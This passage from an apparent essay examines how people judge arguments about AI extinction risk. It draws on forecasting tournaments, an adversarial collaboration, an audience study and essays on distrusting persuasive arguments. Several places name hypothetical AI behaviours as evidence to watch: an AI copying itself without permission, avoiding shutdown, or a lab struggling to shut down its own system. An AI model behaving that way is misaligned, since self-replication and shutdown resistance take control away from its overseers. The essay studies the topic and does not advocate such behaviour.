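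Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The first is the objections that occur to anyone who starts thinking about an issue, the second is the standard answers, and the third is the replies to those answers. He realised that nearly all his own objections were in the first layer. In a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, he had mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording never came out, which he thinks was probably because he had so little to say that was new to Yudkowsky. He has since read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found it better than he expected. He is still too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

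His experience shows that a brilliant outsider can rely for years on objections that specialists answered long ago. Finding those answers takes a few hours, which is a good reason to spend at least that long before dismissing the danger. But devoted defenders of any theory develop standard answers to objections, and the stranger may well have a reply to everything a seismologist could say about his resonance. Someone who has read only the objections and the standard answers doesn't yet know which side has the better arguments.

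*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections with a moderator for about 35 minutes and then took questions. The respondents' median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

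Newcomers may have changed their views most because they had more to learn from sound arguments, or because they would have moved towards whatever view a fluent speaker presented. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because no similar audience heard a sceptic. Soares also co-wrote the study. The newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, which is a large increase for an hour with one advocate.

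### Four months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much longer test in 2022, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers. The others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead but usually no specialist knowledge.

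*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type (experts or superforecasters), and finally debated in groups that mixed the two. They typically spent dozens of hours on this. The Institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

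Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a summary written with the Institute. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

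The debate barely affected these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. As support, Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

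Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. They argued in slow online threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts weren't a random sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

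People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament hadn't tested it. The table may therefore be better evidence that the two groups disagree than of either group's actual credence.

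The two groups disagreed about the risk but agreed about where to put more effort. The Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among various threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though months of argument had not convinced the superforecasters that the risk was above 1 per cent. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of these threats.

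### Looking for evidence that would settle the matter

The next year, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a smaller group more time together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the Institute's report on the group, which included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

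The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason for the change. Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would produce the sceptics' shift. Moving them from 0.12 to 20 per cent would take a ratio of about 200.

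If such a catastrophe is about as bad as extinction, the eight weeks wouldn't have changed either group's decision about the $50,000 pause, because the sceptics stayed well below its 1 per cent threshold and the worried group stayed well above it. But the discussion did clarify what they disagreed about. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The groups also agreed on the capability premise over the long run, since both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields.

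The two groups differed over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, their estimates of the risk were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group.

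Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this question was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. News about AI's economic effects, or about most of its other abilities, would have closed less of it.

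Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. This makes sense if the peers have seen something new. But if everyone is watching everyone else, one person's change of mind could spread through the group without any new evidence.

### Scoring questions before asking them

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions in *Conditional Trees*, another of the Institute's studies. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would substantially change their estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how much they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. The study scored each question's value as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

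The best question, at 6.3 per cent, was whether AI will cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The next, at 3.6 per cent, was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year. A famous bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to imitate a human in conversation, scored under 0.3 per cent. On average, the new questions due to be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting websites. The exact scores mean little because only eight people made the estimates, which were unusually difficult and often done very quickly. The ranking is still useful because it suggests that much of the public argument is about events that would hardly change anyone's view of extinction.

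The scores measure how far an answer would move people's beliefs, which can differ from how useful the answer would be for a decision. Suppose someone with a 0.1 per cent credence in extinction considers two possible events. The first has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise that credence to 0.5 per cent. The second has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would raise it to 10 per cent. Allowing for the fall in credence if the event doesn't happen, learning whether the first event happens would move the person's credence by 0.08 percentage points on average, compared with 0.02 for the second.

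But the first answer could never bring this person above the 1 per cent threshold for supporting a pause, so it has no value for that decision. The second could, and on the earlier figures it would be worth about $450 per American if it came early enough for a pause to help. An investigator who wants to know whether to pause should therefore give some attention to unlikely but decisive events, which a measure of average belief change can undervalue.

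### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
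| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this assumes the results are independent. Faster AI progress than either group expected probably explains all four results, so the combined evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1.

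This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' doubts about capability, but across all subjects they were about as accurate as the experts on short-term questions. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that current trends would continue. The people with the best short-term records didn't tend towards either side on extinction, so those records can't settle the argument.

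Superforecasters have also been slow to learn from their mistakes about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test between 2021 and 2023 in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters predicted benchmark scores. Both groups predicted scores that were too low at first. By the second year the researchers' predictions had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

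More recently, superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 people gave in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months. Four months of organised debate in 2022 narrowed disagreement about extinction much less, though impact is easier to agree on because it includes benefits as well as harms.

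The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a later round of the same project, suggests that both sides, despite their remaining disagreement, think AI will probably do serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. Experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one that large happened. How governments respond to the first serious AI accident would therefore be useful evidence for both sides.

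### Distrusting a convincing argument

Some people think reading arguments is a poor way to test them, however long the reader spends. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) describes reading books of eccentric ancient history. Each author convinced him, then critics convinced him the author was wrong, then the author's reply convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading several such authors, who were all persuasive but contradicted one another. He concluded that in subjects he knew little about, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. He thinks most people are right not to change their lives whenever they lose an argument.

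Bayes' rule supports him. If a skilled advocate could convince a beginner of 90 per cent of true theories and 80 per cent of false ones, the beginner would be only about 1.1 times as likely to be convinced by a true theory as by a false one. A specialist who read the same arguments and accepted 90 per cent of true theories but only 5 per cent of false ones would be 18 times as likely. The biologist with the stranger's letter is in the beginner's position, and so are most people at a talk about superintelligence.

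The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar argument about AI in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagines visitors in robes and beads who spend an hour convincing their host that a UFO is coming and that humanity must prepare. They still look like a cult from the outside, and he thinks the host should trust that impression over an argument he can't refute. Cegłowski also objected to the AI arguments themselves, but he thought it was just as important to ask how believing them affects people, for example by encouraging clever programmers to think that the fate of the world depends on them.

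Jeremy Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness goes further than either. He argues that someone can still know a conclusion is false after finding every step of the argument for it compelling and failing to find a flaw. Most people do this with Zeno's proofs that nothing can move. They are sure there is a mistake somewhere, and they don't have to become less sure each time they fail to find it.

Fantl's defence covers only people who know that the conclusion is false. People know that an arrow reaches its target because they have seen things move, but nobody has comparable evidence that a superhuman AI would be harmless. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or even a 0.1 per cent chance, that AI will cause extinction can't claim to know in that way that the danger is imaginary.

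Cegłowski's test can also give different results at different times. In 2016 a listener could fairly associate the idea of AI extinction with a small, peculiar subculture. Since then, surveys have found that many AI researchers take it seriously, and some of the field's most eminent figures have begun campaigning about it. The claim now looks much less like a cult's, though the arguments for it might be no better. Appearances are a sensible way to decide what to read first, but they can lag far behind the evidence.

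Anyone who distrusts clever arguments has to distrust the reassuring ones too. If Soares can talk a beginner into fear, Steven Pinker could talk them out of it, so a beginner who ignores both keeps whatever credence they started with. Alexander doesn't recommend helplessness for every question. He thinks specialists should take arguments in their own field seriously, and he helped write "AI 2027".

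People who can't judge an argument usually defer to experts, but on AI extinction they would have to decide which experts to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Perhaps learning about the subject makes people worry, or perhaps only people who are already worried learn about it. The self-described experts at Harvard, who already knew the arguments, didn't become more worried after hearing them again.

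Readers of the Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration discussed why the worried group relied more on long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. One suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because history supports the other side by default. A second reader thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade intelligent people with good predictive records probably isn't an exception. This reader added that the worried group had more to lose by changing their minds, since their work would seem less important. Superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress weaken the second reader's reply but don't defeat it, because those forecasts were mostly about how well AI would do on tests, and the sceptics' main doubts about extinction are about other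 things.

### Watching predictions instead

Someone who distrusts their own judgment of arguments can still check predictions, as the scientist could with the stranger's tremors. A gifted writer can hide a weak step in a book about AI extinction, but can't affect whether an AI copies itself onto another computer without permission. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics in the collaboration, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

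The method works only if the two sides predict different things. Believers and sceptics can both expect AI to keep improving at mathematics, and then another impressive proof is little evidence about extinction. Even the best questions scored poorly, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about events that will come late, perhaps too late to act on. People may also explain away their failed predictions unless someone has written down in advance what would count as failure.

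A beginner with a free afternoon could use the colleague's reading list to find out what worried and sceptical people each expect from AI by 2030, without trying to decide who is right. If the worried expect a laboratory to struggle to shut down one of its own systems, and the sceptics think this very unlikely, the beginner could check the news once a year to see whether it has happened. This would take a few minutes, and a persuasive speaker couldn't distort the result.

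### The effect on other concerns

Critics sometimes object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or treating some groups unfairly. If so, even a useful investigation could harm other people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

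Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about present problems than about extinction, regardless of which headlines they read. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results that the public needs to understand both kinds of risk.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by campaigners, tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that public concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, talk of extinction isn't the most effective way to make people worry about AI.

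The headline experiments are good evidence about worry, since people seem able to worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about time and money. Front-page space is limited, and a researcher who spends a year on extinction doesn't spend it on biased hiring software. If the medians are typical, the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration spent about 1,200 hours on it in total. Tsimerman's decision took a Fields medallist away from mathematics, although he already saw little future in the kind of research he enjoyed.
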